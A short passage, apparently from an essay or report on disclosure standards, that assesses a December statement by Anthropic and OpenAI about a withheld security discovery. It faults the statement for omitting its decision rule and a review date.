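Anthropic and OpenAI's December statement met part of this standard, because it described the kind of harm, and Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery. The statement left out the rule the companies had applied and a date for reviewing the decision, although publishing them would have given attackers almost no further information.
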